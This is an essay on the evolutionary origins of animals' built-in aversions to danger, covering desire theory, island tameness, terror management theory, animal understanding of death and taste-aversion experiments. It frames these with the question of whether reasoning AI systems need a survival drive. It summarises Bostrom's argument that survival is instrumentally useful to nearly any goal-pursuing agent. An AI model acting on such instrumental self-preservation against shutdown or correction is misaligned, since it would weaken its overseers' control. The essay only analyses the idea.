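# Why evolution gave animals a built-in aversion to deadly dangers, and whether AI systems that reason need one

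## What it means to value survival for its own sake

Animals avoid many things that could kill them, mostly without reasoning. Burns hurt, a lack of air brings on panic, and a dark shape that grows quickly overhead sends many animals running before they have learned anything about predators. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have offered several explanations of why evolution produced these built-in aversions. AI researchers have asked whether a machine that can reason about its own future would also need a built-in wish to go on existing. Both discussions depend on the distinction between wanting to survive for its own sake and wanting to survive because survival is useful for something else.

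### One gazelle, three designs

A gazelle runs when a lion comes out of the long grass. At least three kinds of internal mechanism could cause it to run, and someone who watched this happen only once could not tell which one did.

The simplest defense a gazelle could have against a lion is a reflex. A large shape moving in a certain way triggers flight through a fixed connection from eye to muscle. Nothing in the gazelle marks the lion as bad, and the encounter need not change what the gazelle does tomorrow. If running is the wrong response, because a second lion is waiting ahead, the reflex can't produce a different one.

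A gazelle with a built-in aversion to danger is more flexible. The sight of a lion makes it afraid, which it finds unpleasant without having to learn to, and it does whatever seems likely to end the fear, such as running, standing still, or pushing into the middle of the herd. The fear also affects what it learns and chooses later. The gazelle learns to dislike the waterhole where the lion appeared, and when it is thirsty it weighs that dislike against its thirst.

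Now suppose that the gazelle feels no fear but reasons well. It wants to raise its calf and believes that it cannot do so if it dies, so it concludes that it should stay alive. It also believes that the lion will kill it unless it runs, so it runs. This gazelle wants to live only because it has reasoned that living serves its other goals. If it had no calf and wanted nothing else from the future, it would have no reason to run.

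Real brains combine these designs. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) describes the primate brain as a hierarchy of routes to action, in which evolution added new levels and left the old ones working. Reflexes, such as pulling a limb away from something painful, run through the spinal cord and brainstem. Higher levels handle learned responses, habits and goal-directed actions. These ultimately depend on things an animal innately finds rewarding or punishing, such as pain or, when it is hungry, the taste of food. Rolls suggests that there may be around 100 of these innate rewards and punishments, each with its own genetic basis. Multi-step reasoning is at the top, in humans and any other animals capable of it.

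Experimenters can sometimes tell these levels apart by changing what an outcome is worth to the animal. They feed it one food until it wants no more, then let it work for that food. If it stops working at once, the value of the food was guiding it; if it carries on, the action has become a habit that the situation triggers directly. There is no obvious way to run the same test on survival, because nobody can make an animal temporarily sated with being alive. Even with humans, asking them why they acted doesn't settle the matter. Rolls (2019), in *Emotion and reasoning in human decision-making*, warns that when people explain a choice made by the older, emotional system, the explanation may be a confabulation, a plausible reason that they supply afterwards. For example, a father who leaps back from a snake and says he was thinking of his children may be citing a thought that played no part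 in the leap.

### Terminal and instrumental desires

The fearful gazelle and the reasoning one differ in where their motive comes from. *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) describes practical reasoning as a causal process in which a desire and a belief together produce a new desire or sustain an existing one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (2025 revision), someone wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and together these cause a desire to go there. That desire combines with another belief to produce another desire, and so on, until the person wants to do something simple enough to just do, such as taking a step.

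Desires that arise in this way are instrumental: the person has them only because they believe that satisfying them will lead to something else they want. Not every desire can be like this, because the chain would then either run back for ever or go round in a circle. Somewhere there must be desires that no such step produced and no such step sustains. These are terminal desires, and their objects are what people want for their own sake. (Stich's word for them is "ultimate", and other writers prefer "final" or "intrinsic".)

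The reasoning gazelle's terminal desire is to raise its calf, and it wants to live as a means to that. It would also run if its terminal desire were simply to live. Psychological hedonists hold that people have terminal desires only for pleasure and against pain, so they would say that people want to live because they expect life to bring pleasure or dying to hurt. Stich also describes a less restrictive form of egoism, the view that all terminal desires are self-interested. This form counts the desire to survive as terminal, along with desires for wealth, power and prestige. Two philosophers could therefore agree about everything a person does to stay alive and still disagree about whether that person values survival terminally.

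The practical difference lies in what would make the desire go away. An instrumental desire needs its supporting belief. If the reasoning gazelle became convinced that its calf would do just as well without it, its desire to live would lose that support, whereas a terminal desire to live has no such support to lose. (Stich thinks that some belief-like states are too "sticky" for new evidence to dislodge, which would make certain derived desires steadier than this suggests.)

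A desire is terminal if its object is wanted for its own sake, whether or not the desire is built in. The philosophers Piccinini and Schulz, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguish several sources of desire, including innate dispositions, learning and instrumental reasoning. They argue that learning from reward, an ancient ability found even in sea slugs, can also give an organism new terminal desires.

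A terminal desire also does not have to be strong. A person can want to live for its own sake and still want something else more. A motive's strength has to be set separately from whether it is terminal. In Stich's example, a tiger on the path must frighten a person far more than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away.

To value survival for its own sake in the strict sense, an animal would need some idea of its own life continuing or ending. A gazelle's fear is about the lion, or perhaps about the unpleasantness of the fear itself. It is doubtful whether most animals have a general aversion to death, but a built-in aversion to particular dangers can keep them alive without one. People who say that evolution gave animals "a survival instinct" often confuse the two kinds of aversion.

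### Why the mechanism evolved and what the animal wants

Gazelles run from lions because gazelles that ran left more descendants than those that did not. A gazelle running from a lion is also running because it is afraid. Both explanations can be true, since fear is the mechanism that moves the animal now, and the difference in descendants is why evolution favoured that mechanism.

The word "ultimate" has different meanings in biology and in the philosophy of motivation. In biology, an "ultimate" explanation of a behaviour is one in terms of its adaptive value, and *Precis of Emotion and Decision Making Explained* (Rolls, 2014) uses the word in that sense. In the philosophy of motivation, an "ultimate" (or terminal) desire is a desire for something for its own sake. A reader of both literatures can therefore wrongly infer from "reproduction is the ultimate explanation of this behaviour" that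 "reproduction is what the animal ultimately wants".

Stich uses altruism to show how much a behaviour's evolutionary effects can differ from the motives behind it. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers the reproductive prospects of the organism that performs it and raises those of another. Even a plant, which has no mind, could be altruistic in this sense. A mother may want her child's welfare for its own sake, which makes her psychologically altruistic, but her care is not altruistic in the biological sense if it spreads her own genes. Neither kind of altruism therefore implies the other. Similarly, selection favoured animals that stayed alive, but this does not establish whether a given animal wants to live, wants to get away from something painful, or has no wants at all.

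Behavioural ecologists often model animals as if they were weighing the advantages and disadvantages of their actions, but Rolls says the animal need not be thinking about either. Evolution has produced a mechanism that takes account of factors such as the energy in a food, the delay before eating it and the risk of meeting a predator on the way, and selects the behaviour with the best net reward. On this account, genes specify the goals of action but not the actions themselves. This requires less genetic specification than listing every response, and it lets the animal adjust to circumstances its ancestors never met.

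It also means that desires need not serve reproductive success. Rolls's example is a person who decides not to have children to devote themselves to science, medicine, music or literature. The capacity to make long-term plans presumably evolved because it often helped to spread genes, but people who have it can use it for their own purposes.

### Fitness, reward and learning

Biologists often define an organism's fitness as its expected number of offspring. A gazelle that dies at six after raising four calves has left more offspring than one that lives to fifteen and never breeds. Many biologists use a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts the copies of its genes that an organism passes on by helping its relatives. On either measure, survival matters only for what it contributes to later generations, so a parent that dies defending its young may be fitter than one that saves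 itself.

A reward function is the rule that says how good or bad each situation is for a learning agent. It differs from fitness, although one can imagine a reward function that copies fitness exactly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe one in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. If fitness were the number of children produced, the rule would give one unit of reward at each birth and nothing at any other time. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a similar rule for artificial agents, which would receive reward for every time step on which an agent carrying the same genetic material is alive. Animals have other rewards as well, since they find sweetness pleasant and injury painful long before they have any offspring.

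The term "reward function" fits machines better than it fits animals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts artificial intelligence, where an engineer supplies the reward function, with biology, where researchers trace the source of motivation back to evolution. Some theories derive reward from the body's need to keep essential variables within liveable limits, but they too rely on evolution to explain those limits. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have led to preferences of some kind. A gazelle's reward function is a summary of what its nervous system treats as good and bad, not a rule that anyone wrote down.

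Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to choose the actions that bring more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, includes a gazelle calf among its examples. The calf struggles to its feet within minutes of birth, and half an hour later it is running at 20 miles per hour. Evolution gave the calf its legs and much of its starting knowledge, but it can also tell when it has fallen, and it uses that experience to run better.

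Sutton and Barto also separate reward, which is how good a situation is right now, from value, which is how much reward the agent can expect from that point on. A waterhole is rewarding to a thirsty gazelle, but its value may be very low if lions lie in wait there. The gazelle has to estimate this value from experience or work it out some other way.

The last term, "bounded agent", means an agent with limited foresight, memory, knowledge or computing time. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird that hunts for worms in a small grid of dead-end corridors in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. Reaching a worm can require looking up to eight steps ahead. A bird that can plan only three steps ahead will often find no worm at the end of any plan it considers, so its desire for worms gives it no reason to go one way rather than another. Tamborski and Abel (2025) study agents that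 must divide a fixed amount of memory between modelling their surroundings and planning with the model in *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Real animals, humans and computers are all bounded in these ways, though to very different degrees.

### The puzzle

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that survival is useful to almost any agent with a goal. If the goal extends into the future, an agent that survives will often be able to make it more likely to be achieved, so the agent has an instrumental reason to survive. The argument doesn't specify the goal, and it applies about as well to raising a family as to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, one of Bostrom's examples.

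An agent has reason to value survival as a means to a goal only if the goal lies in the future, the agent's presence makes a difference to it, and the agent can see that it does. Someone whose only aim will be complete by this evening gains little from living until tomorrow. Bostrom points out that software agents that can easily make exact copies of themselves may have little need to preserve any one copy. He also remarks that humans seem to value their own survival at least partly for its own sake, and that designers could build artificial agents that don't.

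For a gazelle, however, the conditions nearly always hold. It has to stay alive, at least for now, to eat, mate and keep its calves alive. If it could reason, it could work this out and would want to live because of its other desires. A separate, built-in motive to survive would seem redundant. It would also be a burden, since an animal has to grow and maintain the machinery behind it.

Gazelles cannot reason like this, which must be a large part of why evolution gave them a built-in aversion to deadly dangers. But it isn't a full explanation, because humans can reason this way and still gasp for air and shrink back from cliff edges. These reactions may be leftovers from ancestors that could not reason, or they may still do something that reasoning does badly. In the second case, a better reasoner might or might not be able to manage without them.

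The literature contains four main suggestions about what reasoning does badly. The most familiar is that reasoning can be too slow, since a lion may arrive before an animal finishes a chain of inferences, whereas fear acts at once. The second is that reasoning can be unreliable. If an animal's desire to live rests on its beliefs, a bad argument or a misleading experience could remove that desire. The third is that working out the danger afresh at every rustle in the grass would use up energy and attention that an animal needs for feeding. The fourth is that ancestral animals knew too little, and could think too few steps ahead, to discover what staying alive was worth to them.

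## Since Darwin: what animals are built to avoid

When Charles Darwin landed on the Galápagos Islands in 1835, the birds had almost no fear of people. He wrote in his diary that little birds hopped about the bushes within three or four feet of him and weren't frightened when someone threw stones at them. He pushed a large hawk off a branch with the end of his gun. A mockingbird landed on the rim of a tortoiseshell pitcher he was holding, drank from it, and stayed while he lifted it off the ground. On Charles Island, which people had colonised about six years earlier, he saw a boy sitting by a well, killing doves and finches with a switch as they came to drink. The boy already had a small heap for his dinner and said he did this regularly.

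A bird could dread dying without knowing that people kill, so tameness alone doesn't show that these birds lacked an aversion to death. But the doves kept coming to a well where a boy sat with a heap of dead doves, so any aversion to death they had was not protecting them.

Darwin doubted that the Galápagos birds were tame only because the islands had few predators, because he had seen tame geese in the Falkland Islands, where foxes, hawks and owls lived. The geese nested on small islets, which he took to be a precaution against the foxes, yet they let people walk up to them. In Tierra del Fuego, where people had hunted for ages, birds of the same species were wary. Darwin concluded that fear of people is a specific instinct that doesn't depend on general caution. He also thought that it must be inherited. Few young birds in England had been hurt by a person, yet even nestlings were afraid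 of people, while many birds in the Galápagos had been chased and injured and still hadn't learned to keep away. He wrote as if the lessons of one generation could become the instincts of a later one. Biologists now explain this pattern by selection. Where people hunted, the birds that fled left more young.

### Flight distances on islands and mainlands

Biologists measure an animal's wariness by its flight initiation distance, which is how close a person walking towards it gets before it flees. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, compared published distances for 66 species of lizard from five continents and islands in the Atlantic, Pacific, Caribbean and Mediterranean. They used only studies in which a researcher had walked steadily, at 0.4 to 1.2 metres per second, towards lizards unused to people.

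Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and the further an island was from the mainland, the closer people could get. Lizards fled sooner if they were larger or if the person approached quickly. Body size, approach speed and distance from the mainland together accounted for about 43% of the variation between species, and about 65% among island lizards alone. After accounting for these factors, how closely species were related made little difference, which counts against the possibility that the islands happened to be settled by lizards from unusually tame families. Cooper and colleagues did not measure how many predators each island had, and they acknowledge that each generation might learn some of its tameness, though they expect much of it is genetic.

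Birds show a similar pattern. *How to behave when marooned* (Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues, 2022) reviews dozens of comparisons between island and mainland animals. In one, 11 species of Falkland birds let people come closer than birds in mainland Argentina did. The British Ornithologists' Union describes measurements of brown noddies, a kind of tern, at three sites. Even at the site where they were wariest, the birds let a person come within 4.4 metres on average, and on one islet they let people come closer still after two weeks of repeated approaches.

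Some island animals are warier than their mainland relatives. Gavriilidi and colleagues list a Japanese shrike that flees sooner on islands where rats are more of a threat to it, and Galápagos lava lizards that flee sooner on islands with introduced cats. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports an attempt to catch whiptail lizards in and around Baja California, in which 58.2% escaped on the islands but only 14.4% on the mainland. One suggested reason is that collectors had been taking the island lizards for the pet trade. Wariness therefore seems to depend on which enemies an animal's population has faced, and living on an island matters mainly because islands usually have fewer of them.

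The Galápagos marine iguana shows how specific an animal's fear can be. In *A physiological basis for island tameness* (2009), Vitousek, Tarlow and Wikelski compared how iguanas responded to people and to the Galápagos hawk, which has long preyed on them. When a hawk approached, the iguanas' heart rates rose sharply before they ran. They also moved away from people, but without the racing heart that prepares an animal to escape successfully. In *Island tameness* (2010), Vitousek, Romero and colleagues attribute the weak response both to a failure to recognise the new predator and to a shortage of the hormones that normally drive escape. According to studies that Gavriilidi and colleagues reviewed, iguanas on a predator-free islet fled sooner after people had chased them, but still too late to escape a real predator.

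People have hunted in Australia for tens of thousands of years. Researchers played recordings to wild marsupials there (kangaroos, wallabies, pademelons and possums), and *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* reports that the animals fled from human voices in 44.3% of trials. The sound of dogs was the next most frightening, at 18.6%.

Animals can lose these defences where nothing hunts them, because running from every passing shadow wastes energy and leaves food and mates behind. The loss can be fast. Cooper and colleagues cite a lizard population whose flight distance shrank within 30 years of its introduction to a safer island, although they also cite deer that may have kept their responses to a particular cat for thousands of years after it disappeared. Running speed follows the same pattern. In *What Need for Speed?*, a 2025 study of lizards on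 islands with different predators, lizards living with predatory mammals sprinted fastest, those with only other kinds of predator were slower, and those with no predators were slowest.

Species can go extinct because they don't fear what kills them. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* cites an estimate that 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, and attributes this largely to the animals' vulnerability to introduced predators and hunters. With a general aversion to death and some ability to recognise what was killing them, these animals might have coped better with cats, rats and guns.

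### The dispute over a survival instinct

A well-known theory in social psychology nonetheless starts from a general drive to stay alive. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory in 1986 from the writings of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2007) set out its reasoning in *On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution*. Humans, like other living things, are biologically predisposed to stay alive. Unlike other animals, they can think about themselves and the distant future, so they realise that they will die and that it could happen at any time. This knowledge conflicts with their desire to live and could produce overwhelming terror. People keep the terror down by believing in a culture that gives life meaning and by feeling that they are valuable members of it. This offers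 them a kind of immortality, either in an afterlife or through something that outlasts them.

In *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, the evolutionary psychologist David Buss (1997) argued that survival cannot be the "master motive" of humans or any other organism, because it matters in evolution only as far as it contributes to reproduction. He agreed that many human traits, including the fear of heights and the avoidance of predators, evolved because they helped people survive. But a peacock's tail uses up energy and attracts predators, and it evolved anyway because it also attracts mates. Buss explained men's risk-taking in the same way. He argued that in ancestral conditions, men who took certain risks gained status and mates, and left more descendants than men who never took them. He saw the fact that men were dying on average seven years earlier than women as a result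 of this risk-taking, although the gap could have other causes as well.

Buss also asked why knowing about death should make people anxious, rather than leading them to plan their lives carefully or have as much sex as possible while they can. Human fears are mostly about snakes, spiders, darkness, heights and strangers. We would expect this if each fear evolved in response to a particular danger, but it is harder to explain if they all come from a single dread of dying.

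Eight years later, Navarrete and Fessler's *Normative Bias and Adaptive Challenges* (2005) took the criticism further, arguing that staying alive is too general a problem for selection to have produced an instinct that solves it. Escaping a predator and surviving a drought require different behaviour. Selection can favour a response to a specific stimulus if that response has reliably helped in the past, but no single response keeps an animal alive in every situation.

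Navarrete and Fessler's best example is the Alaskan salmon. A salmon with a survival instinct would stay in the ocean during the breeding season, away from the grizzly bears that line the streams. Instead, salmon swim upstream past the bears to breed, and they die soon afterwards even if no bear catches them. In a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *Is terror management theory dying?*, Navarrete and Fessler allow that salmon may be afraid of predators, "but almost certainly not death". They would accept a predator-avoidance instinct, but not a survival instinct.

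Landau and colleagues replied that this argument relies on a very narrow definition of an instinct, as a fixed response to a limited set of stimuli. By that standard, they pointed out, humans would have no instinct for language, company or aggression either. The reply is fair, since selection can produce abilities useful in many situations, and nothing in evolutionary theory rules out a general motive. But an animal can have a general motive to survive only if something in its brain keeps track of survival, and the salmon shows that such a motive would often have to be overridden.

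Supporters of the theory have since adjusted how they describe it. The Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory* now refers to a predisposition toward self-preservation "in the service of reproduction", which accepts Buss's main point about evolution. This also makes the theory's next step harder to justify, because it is unclear why a predisposition that serves reproduction should turn into terror at the thought of a death that may be fifty years away.

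By 2007, the theory's supporters could also cite more than 300 experiments. In a typical study, some participants write briefly about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them physically as they die. Others answer similar questions about watching television, dental pain or failing an exam. All the participants then judge other people. In an early study that Landau and colleagues describe, Christian participants rated a Christian and a Jewish person about equally after the neutral questions, but preferred the Christian after thinking about death. If such results held up, they would suggest that thoughts of death affect people in a way that other unpleasant thoughts do not.

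It is doubtful that they do. Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* examined 4,014 statistical results from 259 articles on the theory and found that 72% were statistically significant. Based on the strength of the significant results, the analysis estimated that only about 14% of the tests should have been significant, which suggests that researchers left many failures unpublished. The gap was wider in a smaller set of results that an independent team had picked by hand as the main test in each study, where 95% were significant and the expected figure was 9%. Chance alone would produce 5%, which was within the margin of error. The analysis leaves no good way to tell which published effects are real, though it doesn't prove that all of them are false.

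Critics of the theory have also run experiments. *Death Concerns and Other Adaptive Challenges* reports that Costa Rican participants supported their own group's ideology more strongly after imagining being socially isolated or needing other people's help, but not after thinking about death. A second study found the same with Americans. These results fit the critics' view that people rally to their group when they need allies. But they come from the same field and deserve some of the same caution.

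Many people plainly fear death, but the experiments give little support to the idea that this fear comes from a survival instinct shared with other animals.

### What an animal would need to know

To fear death itself, rather than a bear or a hawk, an animal would need some idea of what death is. Many animals respond to corpses without any such idea. *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* (Monsó, 2019) describes how ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to the oleic acid that corpses give off. They will remove almost anything that smells of it, including a live, moving nestmate that an experimenter has sprayed with the acid. Rats likewise bury anaesthetised rats, and even pieces of wood, sprinkled with the chemicals of decay.

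Susana Monsó, a philosopher, wanted to know how much more than this an animal would need in order to understand death at all. Psychologists who study children divide the full concept into seven parts:

- **Non-functionality:** death stops the functions of body and mind.
- **Irreversibility:** the dead do not come back to life.
- **Universality:** all living things die, and only living things do.
- **Personal mortality:** I will die too.
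- **Inevitability:** nothing can put death off for ever.
- **Causality:** death happens because the body breaks down.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody can know the exact time of a death in advance.

Children take about ten years on average to master all of this. Monsó argues that to have a minimal concept of death, an animal only needs to recognise, with some reliability, that another individual no longer does what living members of its kind do (non-functionality) and never will again (irreversibility).

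Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020), in *Death is common, so is understanding it*, explain how an animal could learn a minimal concept of death from experience. An animal that lives among others of its kind comes to expect them to move, feed and respond. A corpse violates that expectation, and after encountering enough corpses, the animal learns that the change is permanent. This doesn't require language or the ability to reason about unobservable things, and death is common in the wild, so they expect the minimal concept to be fairly widespread. They leave the question of which species have it to experiments and field observations.

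An animal with this concept need not dread its own death. It could understand that a companion is dead without realising that it could die too. A monkey that sees a leopard kill one of its group might conclude that a leopard could kill any of them, itself included, which would give it a better reason to fear leopards. But Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró distinguish the belief that every individual *can* die from the belief that every individual *will* die. An animal could reach the first by generalising from what it has seen. They think an animal without language is unlikely to reach the second, which is what makes death seem inescapable to humans.

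There is also little reason to expect selection to have favoured such knowledge. An animal that recognises death in others can stop caring for a dead infant, form new social bonds or move up a hierarchy when a rival dies, and the minimal concept is enough for all of these. The physician and biologist Ajit Varki has argued that knowing one's own death is inevitable would be harmful, because the fear would interfere with everything an animal needs to do. Monsó points out that humans have this knowledge and are thriving. Varki's argument therefore can't show that the knowledge is always ruinous, though it might still explain why it is rare.

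### Whether genes could encode a fear of death

Humans do understand that they will die, and in 2022 members of an online forum about AI disputed whether genes could make people afraid of death. Alex Turner, who researches AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argued that genes could not create this fear directly.

Turner argues that genes can help build a circuit that responds to a signal which reaches every member of a species in much the same form, such as a dark patch spreading quickly across the retina or a build-up of carbon dioxide in the blood. Death in general has no such signal. A child forms the idea over several years, perhaps from a dead pet, a grandparent's funeral and awkward conversations, and the brain cells that come to represent it probably differ from one child to the next. To attach fear to the idea, genes would have to specify in advance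 where in the brain it would form. Turner compared this to finding the concept of a tree in a trained artificial neural network, which was hard in 2022 even for researchers who could inspect every number in the network.

If Turner is right, the fear of death must arise indirectly. Genes could make pain, suffocation and the loss of a parent feel terrible, and a child who learns that death involves such things could come to fear death too. Turner's argument rules out only a direct link from genes to the abstract idea of death.

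Another participant in the dispute agreed that the genome contains no fear of death, but said it doesn't need one. On this view, the main human drive is for empowerment, meaning control over one's own future. People learn from their culture what death is, and it terrifies them at once because a dead person controls nothing. The fear of death would then derive from another desire, much like the reasoning gazelle's wish to stay alive for its calf. But control over the future seems about as abstract as death, so anyone who holds this view has to explain how genes could specify a drive for it.

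Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, doubted that humans get their fear of death from culture, because thousands of other vertebrate species have elaborate defences against accidents, starvation, parasites and predators. Animals don't learn these defences from stories, and the defences involve surges of stress hormones like those in a frightened person. Miller said that when biologists speak of an evolved "fear of death", they mean the systems in the brain and body that help animals avoid dying, which don't require conscious understanding.

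The defender of empowerment replied that the abstract fear was what he had been talking about. He accepted that humans seem to have some built-in fears, such as a fear of heights, and a built-in disgust that protects them from contamination. But he thought humans had replaced many inborn responses with learned ones, and noted that babies need constant watching because they show so little fear of the many things that could kill them.

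Much of this disagreement is about what "fear of death" means. Miller's examples are strong evidence for built-in aversions to particular dangers, but not to the idea of death, since most of the animals in them have no such idea. Turner's argument gives no reason to doubt unlearned fears of heights or looming shapes, since the senses can detect both.

### Strong aversions that can be outweighed

The tame birds, the salmon and the argument about genes all suggest that evolution usually produced a collection of separate aversions. An animal may have aversions to suffocation, to injury and to the hawks or snakes that killed its ancestors, but none to something just as deadly that its ancestors never met. Some of these fears are complete at birth, and others emerge only after a little experience.

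Each aversion also has a strength, which determines how much an animal will give up to escape. One way to measure it is flight distance, which is how close a threat gets before the animal flees. A lizard that runs while a person is still far away loses more feeding time than one that waits, but it is less likely to be caught. Cooper and colleagues found that larger lizards ran earlier, probably because a large predator notices them more easily. Lizards also ran earlier from a faster approach, which is more dangerous.

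In an emergency these aversions usually override other drives. A gazelle chased by a lion doesn't stop to graze, and an animal that can't breathe does almost nothing except try to breathe. But they don't always override other drives, and selection would not favour animals in which they did. Salmon swim towards bears to spawn, and parents of many species put themselves between a predator and their young. McGill's *Fear, fearlessness and animal extinction* describes research in which populations could evolve to be bolder even with predators around, because the bolder animals took more risks to find food and mates.

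The question is therefore why evolution gave animals specific aversions, strong enough to override most other motives most of the time, when animals might have learned to avoid the same dangers through experience or reasoning.

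## Since 1966: why deadly dangers cannot be learned by trial and error

In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists would have said that animals could learn to avoid these dangers the way they learn anything else. They believed that all learning followed the same laws, which researchers could discover from any convenient example, such as a rat pressing a lever or a pigeon pecking a key. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, calls this view general-process learning theory. According to this theory, reward made an animal more likely to repeat an action, punishment made it less likely, and it hardly mattered which action or cue was involved. A Macmillan textbook quotes the psychologist Gregory Kimble, who wrote in 1956 that "just about any activity of which the organism is capable can be conditioned", and that it can be conditioned to any stimulus the organism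 can perceive.

If this were true, a gazelle would need no built-in fear of lions. A dislike of pain would be enough, because the gazelle would learn to fear lions by encountering them.

Keller and Marian Breland, who trained raccoons, ducks, chickens and piglets for amusement parks, reported in 1961 that their animals often did not behave as the theory predicted. Evidence from laboratory rats was more damaging, because much of the theory was based on them, while the Brelands had worked with unusual species in unusual settings.

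### Taste, sickness and shock

John Garcia was studying the effects of low doses of radiation when he noticed that his rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber had plastic water bottles and the cages had glass ones, so he suspected that the rats were reacting to a slight taste of plastic. When he sweetened the water in the chamber with saccharin, the effect became much stronger. The radiation was making the rats ill, and they were learning to avoid the taste that came before the illness.

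Garcia and Robert Koelling published their best-known test of this in 1966. Thirsty rats drank sweet water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. Some then got a shock to the feet, while others became ill from X-rays or an injection. Later, the experimenters tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided the "bright, noisy" water much more than the sweet water, and the rats that had been ill did the opposite.

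This pattern is hard to explain if every cue is equally good for learning. If rats simply noticed tastes more than lights, the shocked rats should have avoided the sweet water too. Illness being a harsher punishment than shock can't explain the pattern either, because shock worked better with the light and noise.

Garcia also found that rats could learn to avoid a taste even if the illness came much later. Delays of up to 30 minutes made little difference, and Domjan notes that this kind of learning can occur even when the illness comes several hours after the taste. This is useful because poison often takes a while to act.

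Garcia recalls in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* (1981) that several journals rejected the 1966 paper. Some of the criticism was reasonable, because the experiment had no control groups. A shock might make a rat wary of any strange light, and illness might make it wary of any strange taste, even if the rat had not learned to connect the two. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but fade within minutes or hours. They then gave rats a single pairing of a light or a taste with either shock or illness, and gave them the other punishment a day later so that all these rats had experienced both. Several days after that, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock and a taste that had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned to avoid a light paired with illness or a taste paired with shock.

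Species also differ in which cues they use. Garcia describes hawks that became ill after eating a black mouse and then refused white mice as well. When the black mouse had also tasted different, the hawks backed away from the next black mouse on sight but kept eating white ones.

The psychologist Martin Seligman had a similar experience in 1966. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), he recalls eating filet mignon with sauce béarnaise one evening and vomiting about six hours later. The sauce tasted foul to him from then on, though the steak did not. He soon learned that a stomach flu was going around and that the sauce probably hadn't made him sick, but 13 years later he still couldn't enjoy it. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how an aversion to a food can persist after someone stops believing the food is harmful.

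These results suggest that evolution has shaped what animals learn from a bad experience. A sick rat doesn't have to test everything it saw, heard and tasted that day to find out what made it sick, which matters if the next dose could kill it. But rats often survive a small dose of poison, while prey animals are much less likely to survive a mistake with a predator.

### Bolles and the predator that allows no practice

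Robert Bolles, a psychologist at the University of Washington, considered the case of predators in *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970). At the time, the leading explanation of how animals learn to avoid harm was two-factor theory, described in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning. In this theory, a rat that hears a tone shortly before each shock first learns to fear the tone. It then tries various actions, and when one of them turns off the tone, the relief from fear makes the rat more likely to repeat that action.

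Bolles argued that wild animals could not learn to escape predators by trial and error. A mouse that tries the wrong response to an owl will probably die. Even if it escapes once by luck, it may need many more attempts to learn which of its actions helped. The mice that survive to breed must therefore already have a response that works reasonably well the first time.

Bolles called such responses species-specific defence reactions, which in a rat include freezing and running away. He argued that a frightened animal stops trying other behaviours and relies on this small set, which evolved in its species and hardly changes with experience. Fanselow (2018), in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors*, describes this account as a turning point in fear research because it shifted attention from relief as a reward to what animals naturally do in danger.

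If the argument is right, laboratory animals should learn quickly to avoid a shock when the experimenter requires something they already do when frightened, and slowly otherwise. Rats quickly learn to run out of a box where they get shocks. Many barely learn to press a lever to prevent the shock, although rats readily press levers for food. A frightened rat freezes or tries to flee, and neither helps it press a lever. Pigeons peck for grain all day, but *Decline of Old Assumptions*, an online textbook chapter, notes that they have great difficulty learning to peck a key to avoid a shock.

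Experimenters could also mistake a natural response for a learned one. Garcia describes a famous 1946 study in which cats escaped from a glass-sided box by rubbing against a pole. For decades, textbooks presented this as an example of learning. In 1979, two researchers put cats in a similar box where rubbing the pole did nothing, and the cats rubbed it anyway, much as pet cats rub against their owners' legs.

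Later tests supported only part of Bolles's theory. Crawford and Masterson reviewed them in *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1982), which reuses the title of Bolles's paper. They concluded that frightened rats are very likely to show the reactions he described, but can do other things too. They also found strong evidence that success strengthens at least some avoidance responses, an effect Bolles had given little weight. However, laboratory rats survive their shocks and can try again, so these results don't show how a mouse could learn to escape owls by being caught.

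### Why an animal cannot learn from its own death

Learning by trial and error means changing what one does after seeing how things turned out. An animal that dies has no later behaviour to change, so its own death can teach it nothing. (An artificial agent that "dies" in a simulation can start again with what it has learned, so this is a fact about having one life rather than about learning in general.)

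Dangers that kill only some of the time create a similar problem. If each encounter kills with probability *p*, and an animal needs *n* encounters to learn, the chance that it survives to use what it learned is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a predator kills half the animals it attacks, one animal in eight would survive three attacks, and half would survive one. Selection would therefore strongly favour animals that learned faster, and would favour those that avoided the predator from the start even more.

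Survivors' experience is also misleading because it leaves out the encounters that killed other animals. A gazelle that has walked past lions five times without being attacked has only harmless encounters to learn from. If it judged only by results, it would become less careful each time, making it easier for a hungry lion to kill.

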